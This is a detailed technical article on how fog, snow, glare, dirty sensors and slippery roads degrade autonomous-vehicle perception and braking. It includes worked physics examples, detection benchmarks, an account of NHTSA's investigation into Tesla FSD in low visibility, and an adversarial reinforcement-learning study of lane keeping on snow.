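|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | Natural fog and snow | Camera, infrared, lidar, radar | About 100,000 annotations | *FogDrive* |
| ACDC | Fog, rain, snow, night | Camera | 4,006 images, about 1,000 of them in fog | *FogDrive* |
| K-Radar | Fog, rain, snow, clear | Camera, lidar, 4D radar | 58 sequences, about 35,000 samples | *RAF* |
| CADC | Snow | Lidar with 32 beams | 7,000 frames | Yang and Bos |
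| WADS-3D | Heavy snow | Lidar with 64 beams | 4,100 frames | Yang and Bos |
| Fog-FWL-Real | Machine-made fog | Lidar with full signal | 7,527 frames | Ikeda and colleagues |

In 2021, Hahner and colleagues published some of the first detection scores for the Seeing Through Fog dataset. They trained PV-RCNN, a leading lidar-based detector of the time, on clear weather only. Its average precision for cars, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 77 in clear air, 70 in light fog and 46 in dense fog. For pedestrians in dense fog, it was 42. Adding simulated fog to the training data raised the dense-fog score for cars by about one point and lowered the one for pedestrians by about one point. Detectors have changed since then, so these scores are mainly useful as an example of how steeply dense fog can reduce precision.

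Newer work suggests that weather labels are an unreliable guide to how much a camera can see. *RAF* sorts K-Radar's 58 sequences by visibility in the camera image instead of by type of weather. The image is entirely clear in 21 sequences, partly hidden by the weather in 28, and completely hidden in 9. An average score for "snow" or "fog" can therefore mix images that give a detector plenty of information with images that give it none.

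In 2026, Yang and Bos ran five lidar-based detectors on the WADS-3D and CADC datasets and sorted the frames by the amount of falling snow. Surprisingly, every detector got better at detecting cars as the snow got heavier, in both datasets. In simulation, heavier snow usually makes detection worse, as it did in the *Safety2Drive* tests.

To find out why, Yang and Bos filtered out the snow points and ran the detectors again. On WADS-3D, average precision rose by 6.72 percentage points, so falling snow had hurt detection, but the upward trend remained. They then looked at which features of a scene predicted whether a detector would find a car. The number of lidar points on the car and the car's distance mattered most, while the amount of falling snow hardly mattered.

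Cars in heavy snow returned more points. Yang and Bos suspect, but haven't yet tested, that lying snow enlarges a car and covers its shiny paint with a matt surface, which returns laser light more evenly. The way they graded snowfall may offer another explanation. They used the number of points that their filter removed, and a frame with more points of every kind could also contain more that the filter classifies as snow. Their labels cover only cars, so the results provide no evidence that pedestrians become easier to detect in heavy snow.

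In the same experiment, filtering made almost no difference on CADC but improved detection on WADS-3D. Only the CADC result fits Vattem and colleagues' argument that modern detectors learn to ignore snow by themselves. Yang and Bos conclude that filtering becomes necessary with heavier snow and a higher-resolution lidar. However, they had retrained the detectors on half of the CADC frames but used detectors trained only on clear weather for WADS-3D. Some of the gain on WADS-3D may therefore come from the lack of winter training rather than the density of the snow.

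### Estimating visibility from the sensors

A car that can measure visibility can slow down or detect that it has left its operational design domain. Weather stations measure visibility with a lamp and a detector a fixed distance apart. A car can get a similar result from the fog equation by comparing measurements of the same object at two distances.

Suppose the letters on a road sign differ from their background by 15 brightness levels at 60 metres and by 50 levels at 20 metres. The sign's true contrast does not change, so the ratio of the two differences, 0.3, must equal exp(-β × 40). Solving for β gives 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of 100 metres. The lidar measures the distances, and traffic signs suit this method because they remain detectable in dense fog.

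Low contrast across the whole image is an unreliable sign of fog. Sezgin and colleagues found that overall contrast in their hall was highest in daytime fog, because the fog there spread the brightness values over a wider range. Their lidar data gave more consistent signs of fog and rain. For example, the distance to the nearest lidar point dropped sharply when droplets were in the air. Operators have also used much cruder measures. According to Zhang and colleagues, the University of Michigan's Mcity shuttle stopped running whenever its windscreen wipers had to work continuously.

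Li and colleagues trained a statistical model on their chamber data to predict the visibility their lidar needs to detect a given object. For a very dark object, the model predicts that the lidar needs visibility of about 80 metres when the object is 10 metres away and about 135 metres when it is 25 metres away. The predictions are rough, with an average error of 22 metres for the darkest objects between 20 and 25 metres away.

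All of these methods give one number for the whole scene, which assumes the fog is even. Ikeda and colleagues made their fog patchy because real fog often is. A car could measure good visibility towards a sign on its left while there is dense fog directly ahead.

### Snow-covered lane markings

Once snow has stopped falling, the air is clear and the camera accurately records a white road surface. But the snow on the road covers the lane markings, and no dehazing method or filter can recover them because no light from the paint reaches the lens. As with the ice and the tarpaulin in the previous section, the software may misinterpret an accurate measurement. If it is designed to find two lines, it could mistake a pair of tyre tracks or the edge of a ploughed strip for lane markings.

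Water on the road affects lidar differently from snow. *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information* (2022) describes a method that found lane markings on motorways in Austria and Germany from the strength of their laser echoes. An attempt in the rain failed because the lidar could not detect the road at all under a layer of water. Software may be able to detect that kind of gap in the data, whereas a snow-covered road returns a complete and plausible surface.

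In 2021, Zhang and colleagues wrote that Tesla's Autopilot could manage ordinary rain or snow while the road markings were clear, but struggled when snow covered them. A car with a detailed map can manage without the markings if it can work out its position from buildings, poles and kerbs. Ground-penetrating radar could also help, since it detects layers below the surface that stay the same in winter. Zhang and colleagues rate the effect of snow on this radar as minor, but rate it the hardest of the sensors to install.

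On a snowy road, people tend to follow the tracks of earlier vehicles, which may straddle the painted lines or turn two lanes into one. An autonomous car that keeps exactly to its mapped lane could end up partly in the path of oncoming traffic following the tracks, even if it locates the painted lines correctly.

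## Sun glare and dirty sensors

Low sun and dirty lenses can corrupt sensor readings even when the air is clear. Like fog, they change O, but the fault arises on the sensor's window, inside its lens or in its pixels. A car can do more about this than about fog because it can wash its lenses.

### Saturated pixels

Light that reaches a pixel on a camera chip frees electrons, and the camera measures how many have collected at the end of each exposure. A pixel can hold only a limited number, perhaps 10,000 for a small one. Once it is full, the pixel is *saturated*, and more light does not raise its reading. The image shows the same white whether the light was just enough to fill the pixel or a hundred times stronger.

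Suppose the woman in the dark coat is standing on shaded asphalt while low sun reflects off a wet patch of road beside her. In a normal exposure, a pixel collects 40 electrons from her coat or 100 from the asphalt, so the coat stands out. The reflection would produce 1,000,000 electrons, but a pixel can hold only about 10,000, so the wet patch appears featureless white. An exposure a hundred times shorter brings the reflection down to 10,000 electrons, but the coat then gives only 0.4 and the asphalt 1, too few to distinguish from random error.

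Exposure control therefore only moves the loss from the bright part of the scene to the dark part. Automatic systems are commonly set to keep average brightness at a medium level, so a low sun in the picture makes them darken the shadows, where a pedestrian may be. They also need several frames to adjust, so the image can be almost white just after the camera leaves a dark tunnel.

High dynamic range (HDR) imaging avoids much of this by taking a long and a short exposure in quick succession and joining the usable parts of each. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the strongest and weakest signals it can record. For the pixel above it is 10,000 to 5, or 66 decibels, and a second exposure a hundred times shorter raises it to 106. Makers of automotive chips advertise 120 decibels or more. But anything that moves between the two exposures can get a doubled edge. LED traffic lights flicker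 too fast for people to notice, and a short exposure can catch one while it is off.

### Light on the wrong pixels

HDR does not correct for *veiling glare*, the small share of sunlight that a lens scatters across the rest of the picture. Suppose this glare adds 2,000 electrons to every pixel around the woman, so that her coat measures 2,040 and the asphalt 2,100. The difference is still 60, but the extra light adds noise, because light arrives at random and the random variation in a count is roughly its square root. The difference between one pixel of coat and one of asphalt therefore falls from about four times the noise to slightly less than the noise.

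Software can subtract the average glare, much as dehazing subtracts the brightness of fog, but not the noise it adds. HDR can't remove that noise either, because the stray light falls on the pixels during both exposures. Averaging over patches of 100 pixels cuts the noise tenfold, so a detector may still find a person who is close and fills much of the picture, but miss one who is further away.

Some sunlight also bounces between the glass surfaces and forms *ghosts*, coloured spots or rings on a line through the sun and the centre of the picture. If each surface reflects 0.5% of the light, 1/40,000 of it remains after two reflections. The sun can be more than a million times as bright as a shaded road, so a sharply focused ghost could be at least 25 times as bright as the road. Most ghosts are blurred and much fainter, but at night the ghost of a headlight can look like a real lamp.

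Sunlight interferes less with lidar and radar than with cameras. A lidar receiver filters out light outside a narrow band around the laser's wavelength, but sunlight contains that wavelength too, and the added noise can hide weak echoes from dark or distant objects. Radar is almost unaffected because very little of the sun's energy arrives at 77 GHz. A second type of sensor therefore helps more against glare than against fog, which weakens both cameras and lidar.

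Glare is also easier to forecast than fog. The sun's direction can be calculated from the date, the time and the car's position, and a map shows which stretches of the route point towards it. A car can slow down before it turns into the glare, or take another route.

### Water, mud, salt, ice and insects

Dirt on a camera usually appears as a blur rather than a sharp black spot, because the camera focuses on the road and the dirt is a few millimetres or centimetres from the lens. The amount of light it blocks depends on its size compared with the opening that admits light. A speck 1 millimetre across in front of a 3-millimetre opening blocks about 11% of the light from objects directly behind it, leaving a faint smudge. The same speck in front of a 1-millimetre opening can block all of that light. Small wide-angle cameras on the sides and rear of a car are therefore more vulnerable, and they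 often have no windscreen or wiper in front of them.

A lidar pulse crosses the dirty window twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. If a film on the window lets through 70% of the light, 49% is left after both crossings, before any loss in the air. An object's echo weakens with the square of its distance, so the lidar's range for that object falls by 30%, for example from 200 metres to 140. The film also reflects part of each pulse back into the receiver, which can produce false points at the sensor.

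Radar waves pass through thin dry dirt with little loss because the layer is much thinner than their 4-millimetre wavelength. Liquid water absorbs them strongly. A continuous film of water a tenth of a millimetre thick removes roughly half of the power on the way out and half of the remainder on the way back, leaving a quarter. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so this loss shortens the range by only about 30%. Thick slush can block the radar completely, and a blocked radar detects no objects, just as it would on an empty road.

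| Deposit | Camera lens | Lidar window | Radar cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water droplets | Bend the light and distort patches of the image | Deflect pulses, so some points are missing or misplaced | Little loss from separate drops, a large one from a continuous film |
| Mud | Hides part of the view | Leaves a gap in the point cloud | Matters mainly while wet or thick |
| Dried road salt | Lowers contrast, and glows when the sun hits it | Shortens the range | Little effect |
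| Ice and snow | Blur or hide the view | Scatter or block pulses | Little effect when dry and thin, severe when melting |
| Insects | Leave opaque spots and smears | Leave small gaps | Little effect |

A thin film of salt on the lens may reduce a camera's contrast only slightly under a grey sky, but it scatters direct sunlight across the whole image. A lens that passes inspection in a garage can therefore fail when the vehicle turns towards the setting sun.

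### A test for stains

As a car drives, the scene flows across the image, while a stain stays on the same pixels. Rain and snow in the air keep changing position too. Software can therefore look for contamination by measuring how much each pixel varies over time. For pixel p over N frames, the variance is

V(p) = (1/N) × Σ_t (I_t(p) - Ī(p))²

where I_t(p) is the brightness in frame t and Ī(p) is its average over the N frames. Suppose a clean pixel reads 90, 140, 60, 170 and 110 in five frames as trees, road and parked cars pass behind it. Its variance is 1,464. A pixel behind mud reads 31, 30, 32, 31 and 30, which gives 0.56. The software marks pixels whose variance is barely above the camera's own noise, ignores the bonnet, which is always in the same place, and reports a stain if enough neighbouring pixels are marked.

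The test fails when the car stands still, because every pixel of a quiet street has a low variance. Software can avoid this by running the test only above a certain speed, but a car that picked up ice overnight would have to start driving before the ice could be detected. An empty sky also produces almost constant pixels, and a tunnel wall or a dark field at night can do the same. Collecting frames over several minutes and a few turns solves most of these problems but slows the response to a sudden splash of mud.

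The car in front can cause a more dangerous false alarm. If it keeps a steady distance, its rear stays on nearly the same pixels for minutes, and software that discards "stained" regions could discard the vehicle it most needs to track. The sun also stays in the same part of the image while the autonomous vehicle drives straight, but moves across the image when the vehicle turns.

Thin films cause missed detections instead. A film that passes 70% of the light and adds a constant haze leaves 49% of the variance, or 717 for the clean pixel above, which is far above any sensible threshold for mud. If the film covers the whole lens evenly, there is no clean region for comparison, and the picture resembles one taken in fog.

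Distance can help distinguish fog from a dirty lens. In fog, the contrast between a road sign's letters and their background fades as the sign gets further away. With a dirty lens in clear air, the contrast stays about the same at any distance where the camera can resolve the letters, because the light always passes through the same film on the lens.

Learned soiling detectors instead use a neural network trained on pictures in which people have marked the clean, partly covered and fully covered areas. The network sorts each tile of a new picture into one of these classes. It needs only a single image, so it also works when the car is parked. But people disagree about where a half-transparent smear ends, which makes the labels unreliable. The network can also mistake a blurred puddle or a cloud for dirt, or miss a kind of deposit that was absent from its training pictures. Combining the two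 methods removes some of these errors. For example, if the network marks a cloud as a stain, the mark will move across the image when the car turns, whereas dirt on the lens would stay in place.

The total area of dirt is a poor measure of the danger, because a spot over 2% of the picture can hide the road 100 metres ahead, while a blob over 20% may cover only sky.

### Washing and heating

Cars clean their sensors with wipers, jets of washer fluid and compressed air, and they melt ice with heating wires or a transparent heated layer. Melting a layer of ice 1 millimetre thick on a window of 10 square centimetres takes about 325 joules if the ice starts at -10 °C, so a 10-watt heater needs at least half a minute, and longer in a cold wind. The meltwater leaves droplets that wipers or compressed air must then remove.

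Washing a camera blocks its view for a moment. At 100 km/h a car covers 14 metres in half a second, so it makes sense to clean overlapping cameras one after another. A wash can also help locate the problem. If the picture clears, the problem was on the glass. Otherwise, the cause may be fog, damage or dirt that the jet cannot remove.

Tesla appears to be adding hardware of this kind. Futurism describes a prototype of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, photographed in Chicago covered in road salt, with fluid running from a rear-camera washer. A journalist quoted by Futurism says owners in snowy areas have long asked for such a washer on Tesla's other models.

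Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* reports that Tesla also updated the software for Smart Summon, a feature that drives a parked car to its owner, to identify blocked cameras and to handle snow or condensation on them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation of the feature because incidents were few and minor, but said that closing it did not rule out a safety defect.

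### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

A second investigation, which NHTSA opened on 17 October 2024, concerns more serious crashes involving Tesla's Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one crash, the Tesla killed a pedestrian. When it opened, the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

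On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or presses for a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the number of vehicles covered had risen to 3,203,754. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents, according to its opening notice of the same title (2026).

The alleged defect had also narrowed. In 2024 NHTSA described it as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. In 2026 NHTSA described it as a failure of FSD's degradation detection system to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing notice for the first stage, reports that in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the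 crash. Tesla's records revealed further crashes in similar conditions with missing or late warnings. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA gives no warning times in seconds, but the notice a driver needs can be estimated. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres before braking, and hard braking on a dry road takes about another 55 metres. An alert would have to come when the car was at least 3.5 seconds from a stationary obstacle at that speed. A driver who has been looking at a phone, or into the same low sun, may need longer.

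Tesla developed the detection system when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim that it would have prevented them, and the analysis suggests that the other six would have happened anyway. NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the updated one. The agency also believes that Tesla may have under-reported crashes for part of the period, because gaps in the company's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for them.

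On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, many of them about how the system detects poor visibility. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the time between the first appearance of an obstruction, its detection, the alert and the handover to the driver. It also asks for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training data, and the counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses. NHTSA limits the investigation to conditions the car "cannot clear" by itself. It notes that wipers can deal with general rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation with some light shining into the camera.

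Two of the requests concern a trade-off between comfort and safety. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants the studies behind that decision. NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this led to more missed detections. A quieter alert and a less sensitive detector both make driving more comfortable on the many days when nothing is wrong.

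The best-known request is for material about "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras in the conditions of the nine crashes. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss, though it admits that the contents are unknown. That inference goes too far because, as Playtech's Romanian article *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out, the title could be literal, ironic or about one very specific technical scenario.

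Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those about the radar document, the nine crashes and Tesla's new method of handling glare. No reply is publicly known. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after an unrelated Tesla crash on 13 October 2026, lists no decision in this case in its timeline of US action against the company.

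The public may never see most of the answers. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers its data on eight incidents, and an earlier reply is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the investigation's web page had 55 documents, nearly all of them redacted or requests for redaction.

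### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

Tesla removed the forward radar from new cars in 2021 and later switched it off in older ones. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argues that radar had become a source of error. He wrote in messages published by Electrek that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". Radar can register an echo from a bridge or a metal sign as an obstacle when the camera shows a clear road. The software then has to select one reading over the other, and a wrong selection means needless braking or a collision.

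A noisy radar can make the result worse if the software hasn't learned well when to ignore it. Ideal software would give any sensor no weight whenever it was unreliable, so adding one could do no harm. Musk's argument is therefore about how well Tesla could combine the particular sensors it had. He acknowledged in the same exchange that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, disputes this. He pointed Musk to high-definition radars that were already available and got no answer on that point.

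Musk's second argument, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, is that because people drive with eyes and brains, cameras and neural networks are the way to a general solution. This analogy makes it plausible that cameras are enough in good light, but it is much less convincing for glare, since people crash in glare too, and a driver can lower a sun visor or move their head. Cost also matters. Newsday describes lidar as the more expensive method and notes that Musk has dismissed it as unnecessary.

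His third argument is that Tesla has solved the glare problem. According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Tesla hasn't published a technical description that would let others check this claim. The name suggests that the neural network receives raw electron counts from the chip instead of a processed image. This could help a good deal, because ordinary image processing compresses the brightness scale to suit human eyes and can discard faint differences in shadows and highlights. But it can't recover the true count from a full pixel or remove the noise that veiling glare adds, so a claim that it reduces the degradation would be more believable. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the vehicles that have the feature.

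The case for more sensors is based on physics. Radar measures the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead regardless of sun glare, and with little loss in fog. Jalopnik claims that the conditions in the nine crashes have little effect on radar or lidar. This is true of radar, but dense fog significantly affects lidar, which works best in glare and darkness. Musk has named small, dark animals on grey asphalt as a difficulty in night driving, according to *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Before the change, some of Tesla's engineers reportedly warned him that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

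There is also a little evidence about needless braking, which Musk blames on radar. NHTSA investigated complaints that Teslas braked hard for no reason, and found that some of the complaint and field data matched Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. If radar had been the main cause, removing it should have reduced such complaints. Reports later fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and 3 in early 2026 (NHTSA, 2026), so a camera-only system can evidently improve. Neither trend is strong evidence, because the number of complaints also rose and fell with news coverage.

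The nine crashes are consistent with the case for radar but don't prove it. They show that FSD can lose its view of the road and fail to warn the driver in time, which is enough to support a defect finding against the warning system whether or not radar would have helped. Radar could plausibly have prevented the further crashes, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. It is less clear that radar would have prevented the pedestrian's death, because it detects people less reliably than cars.

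Nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its cars have driven in glare, fog or dust with FSD engaged, so it is unclear whether nine crashes is a high rate. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage, but not broken down by visibility. A comparison with Waymo wouldn't settle the matter either, because Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in software, maps and operating area as well as in sensors, and no driver supervises them.

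A fair test would compare the same software with and without radar in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any validation work on reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 change, which may come close to such a test. Older Teslas still carry the radar that the company switched off, so Tesla could record radar data on those cars and check how often the radar detected a vehicle that the cameras had lost. That would test only the old radar, not the high-resolution kind that Musk agreed would help.

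## Slippery and flooded roads

Ice, packed snow and standing water change T, so a car can measure every distance correctly and still take longer to stop than its software expects. To predict stopping accurately, the software needs to know the tires' grip on the road, which no sensor on an ordinary car measures directly.

### Friction and slip

The friction coefficient, μ, is the largest horizontal force a tyre can exert on the road divided by the load on the tyre. If a tyre carries 5,000 newtons and μ is 0.8, it can brake or steer with at most 4,000 newtons. When all four tyres brake at their limit, the car decelerates at μ × g, where g is 9.81 m/s², regardless of its mass. Braking and cornering share this limit, so a car that uses all its grip to brake has none left for steering.

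A tyre produces force only by slipping a little. Engineers define slip under braking as

s = (v - ωR)/v

where v is the car's speed, ω is the wheel's rate of rotation and R is its radius. Slip is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. As the brakes press harder, slip and force rise together until the force peaks, on dry asphalt usually at a slip of 10% to 20%. Beyond the peak the force falls, and the wheel can lock within a fraction of a second. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure many times a second to keep each wheel near the peak, but they cannot raise the peak itself.

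The distance a car needs to stop from speed v, once the brakes are fully on, is

d = v²/(2μg)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) this gives about 12 metres for μ = 0.8 and 49 metres for μ = 0.2. The ranges below are rough engineering values for ordinary tyres. Tread, rubber and temperature can shift them considerably, and ice is most slippery near 0 °C, when a film of meltwater covers it.

| Surface | Approximate μ | Braking distance from 50 km/h |
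|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7–0.9 | 11–14 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.4–0.7 | 14–25 m |
| Packed snow | 0.2–0.3 | 33–49 m |
| Ice | 0.05–0.15 | 66–197 m |

On a wet road, μ also depends on the car's speed. A tyre aquaplanes when its tread can't push water aside fast enough and a wedge of water builds up underneath and carries the tyre's load. As a rule of thumb, aquaplaning starts at a speed in km/h equal to 6.3 times the square root of the tyre pressure in kilopascals, or about 93 km/h at 220 kPa. Worn tyres can aquaplane at lower speeds.

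### A clear view and a late stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a van that has stopped in its lane. The air is clear, and the lidar detects the van from 150 metres away. The car's driving policy was trained on dry roads, where it learned to brake comfortably at 3 m/s². Stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes 32 metres, so the policy starts to brake 35 metres before the van. But the road is covered in packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, so the car can brake at no more than 1.96 m/s² and hits the van at 27 km/h.

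The software had tracked the van correctly for more than eight seconds before it braked. To stop in time, it needed to start braking at least 49 metres away or approach at no more than 42 km/h. Reacting after the braking proved weak would have been too late, because one second after the brakes went on, the car had 22 metres left and needed 36 to stop.

When μ is uncertain, a planner that uses its average value underestimates the danger. If there is a 90% chance that the road is dry (μ = 0.8) and a 10% chance that it is icy (μ = 0.1), the average μ is 0.73, which gives a braking distance of 13.5 metres. The average braking distance, weighted by probability, is 21 metres, and on ice the car needs 98 metres. The planner should therefore consider the whole range of plausible values.

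### False speeds from slipping wheels

Low friction also causes one real data error inside the car. When a tyre slips, the wheel-speed sensor still measures the wheel's rotation correctly, but the software calculates the car's speed and distance travelled incorrectly from that rotation.

If all four wheels of a car travelling at 50 km/h lock for three seconds on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car slides 37 metres and is still moving at 39 km/h. The wheel-speed sensors read zero throughout, as if the car had stopped at once. A planner that relied on these readings could place the car before a junction it has already entered. Anti-lock brakes reduce the error but do not remove it. At a steady slip of 15%, the sensors register about 42 metres of a 49-metre stop. A spinning wheel causes the opposite error by adding distance the car never travelled.

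Inertial sensors make the large errors easy to detect. If the measured wheel speed drops from 50 km/h to zero in 0.2 seconds, the implied deceleration is 69 m/s², about seven times g, while the accelerometer shows 1 m/s². Tyres on a road cannot brake that hard, so the software can ignore the wheel speed and estimate the car's speed for a few seconds by adding up the accelerometer readings. This works only briefly, because if the software treats the road as level, a 1% slope adds an acceleration error of about 0.1 m/s², which becomes a speed error of 1 m/s after ten seconds.

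Cameras and lidar provide a further check by tracking fixed objects such as buildings and kerbs. Radar can measure ground speed from the Doppler shift of stationary objects. These measurements do not depend on the tyres. However, a plain white landscape has few features to track, and falling snow adds moving points that the software has to exclude.

Small errors are harder to detect. A typical filter predicts the car's speed, compares it with the wheel reading and rejects the reading if the difference is more than about three times the expected error. If that error is 0.22 m/s, the filter rejects the reading from a locked wheel at 50 km/h, which is wrong by about 14 m/s. A 3% slip at the same speed produces a difference of about 0.4 m/s, less than twice the expected error, so the filter accepts the reading and the position estimate slowly drifts. Comparing the wheels with each other does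 not help if all four slip by the same amount.

### Why gentle driving hides ice

Software can detect a tyre's grip only when the tyre exerts force on the road. Cruising at 50 km/h takes a horizontal force of perhaps 2% or 3% of the car's weight, which even ice can supply. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² takes about 10%. If the tyres hold, the software can infer only that the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.1, which is true of both packed snow and dry asphalt.

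Slip-based estimation relies on a subtler sign, the way slip grows with force. The standard brush model treats the tread as a row of elastic bristles that bend before they slide. If each 1% of slip initially produces a force equal to 20% of the load, the model predicts that gentle braking with a force of 10% of the load causes 0.52% slip on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) and 0.62% on packed snow (μ = 0.2). A 1-millimetre difference in the radius of a 32-centimetre wheel changes the apparent slip by about 0.3 percentage points, three times the difference between asphalt and snow.

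The sign becomes much clearer near the limit of grip. When the braking force is 18% of the load, slip is 0.98% on the asphalt and 1.61% on the snow, but by then the car on snow is using 90% of its available grip. Steering can give an earlier hint, because the torque that pulls turned wheels back to straight starts to fall before the sideways force reaches its maximum.

A car could test the road's grip with a brief, firm tap on the brakes, but frequent taps would annoy passengers and alarm the driver behind, and on ice each tap would use up the grip needed for steering. Every slip-based method also measures only the road already under the tyres. If the next bend is shaded and frozen, an accurate measurement from the sunny stretch before it will be misleading.

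### Estimating grip further ahead

Cameras can classify the road surface before the car reaches it. A neural network trained on labelled images sorts each patch of road into classes such as dry, wet, snow and ice, and the software assigns a range of μ to each class. At 50 km/h, a car that recognises ice 30 metres ahead has a little over two seconds before reaching it. Braking at a comfortable 3 m/s², it can slow to 30 km/h within 21 metres. From 100 km/h, the same braking takes 117 metres to reach 30 km/h, and a patch of road that far away is viewed at such a shallow angle that it covers only a few rows of pixels in the camera image.

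Lidar also measures the strength of the returning pulse, which falls sharply on a wet road. Because snow reflects strongly at 905 nanometres and weakly at 1,550, comparing the two wavelengths can help identify it. A car whose lidar uses only one wavelength has to combine the pulse strength with the camera image.

Even a correct surface label leaves the braking distance uncertain. Braking distances for "ice" in the table above vary by a factor of three, and loose snow may lie over clean asphalt or over ice. Black ice is worse, because the classifier may label it as wet.

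Temperature data can resolve some of these cases. In a hypothetical example, a camera classifier flags 90% of black ice but also 5% of ordinary wet road. If only 1 in 200 wet-looking stretches is icy, about 8% of its ice warnings are correct. If the road surface is below freezing and 1 in 5 wet-looking stretches is icy, 82% are correct.

A car's ordinary thermometer measures air temperature, but on a clear night the road can freeze while the air is a few degrees above freezing. Bridges tend to freeze before other road surfaces because they also lose heat from below. An infrared thermometer aimed at the road measures surface temperature, but only close to the car. Weather services and roadside stations can give hours of notice, but their data describe either a whole district or a single point.

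Other vehicles can supply more detail about grip. When a car's anti-lock brakes or traction control activate on a dry-looking bend, it can send the location to cars behind. Waymo describes each of its vehicles as a mobile weather station that shares its data with the rest of the fleet in the city. The method only works if an earlier car braked or turned hard enough to slip, so even a hundred cars crossing the bend smoothly do not prove that it has good grip. A warning also goes out of date when a gritting lorry passes, and a report of good grip goes out of date when meltwater refreezes.

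| Method | Notice at 50 km/h | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre slip | None | Gentle driving, tyre wear and pressure |
| Camera or lidar | About 2 to 4 seconds | Black ice, hidden layers, wide range of μ within a class |
| Temperature and weather data | Minutes to hours | Shade, bridges and other local differences |
| Warnings from other vehicles | Seconds to hours | No earlier slip at that spot, outdated reports, different tyres |

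The methods fail in different circumstances, which is a good reason to combine them. A cold forecast can make the car slow down before it reaches a patch that may be slippery, the camera can locate the patch, and the first light braking can confirm or correct the estimate.

### Learning to keep the lane on snow

Another approach is to train a policy that tolerates poor grip without estimating μ. *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Kamali Iglie, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to lane keeping on snow. The policy learned by trial and error to maximise a reward, which fell when the car strayed from the lane centre or made excessive control movements.

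The paper represents slippage as interference with the car's actions. While the policy trains, a second network, the adversary, learns to choose the steering and throttle commands that do the most harm. The simulated car carries out a blend of the two:

executed action = (1 - α) × policy's action + α × adversary's action

With α set at 0.1, if the policy steers at 0.20 on a scale from -1 to 1 and the adversary steers at -1, the car steers at only 0.08. The policy learns to maximise its reward under the worst such interference, which makes it robust to small deviations of any cause. However, the adversary's share of the control is fixed, whereas a real tyre responds almost perfectly to commands until it reaches its limit and then hardly responds at all.

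Aghdasian and colleagues trained all the policies in the CARLA simulator with the friction coefficient μ fixed at 0.6. They drew artificial snowflakes on the camera images and randomly removed lane markings from one or both sides. They therefore disturbed O and T together.

They developed two algorithms. AR-RDPG first uses a neural network to remove snowflakes from the image. A second network, trained on 1,000 snowy and 1,000 sunny images, then estimates the four coefficients of a curve along the middle of the lane. Finally, a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier moments, sets the steering and throttle. AR-CADPG is an end-to-end design that takes the raw image and the car's speed, heading and distance from the lane centre. Its attention mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1, suppresses irrelevant parts of the image.

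For the final test, the researchers lowered μ to 0.5 and ran each policy on 50 random routes in CARLA. They compared their algorithms with the standard method DDPG and with AR-DDPG, which adds only the adversary. Root mean square error is a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Algorithm | Root mean square error | As a share of lane width | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
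| DDPG | 0.42 m | 12.0% | 0.22 m |
| AR-DDPG | 0.34 m | 9.7% | 0.17 m |
| AR-RDPG | 0.27 m | 7.7% | 0.14 m |
| AR-CADPG | 0.23 m | 6.6% | 0.11 m |

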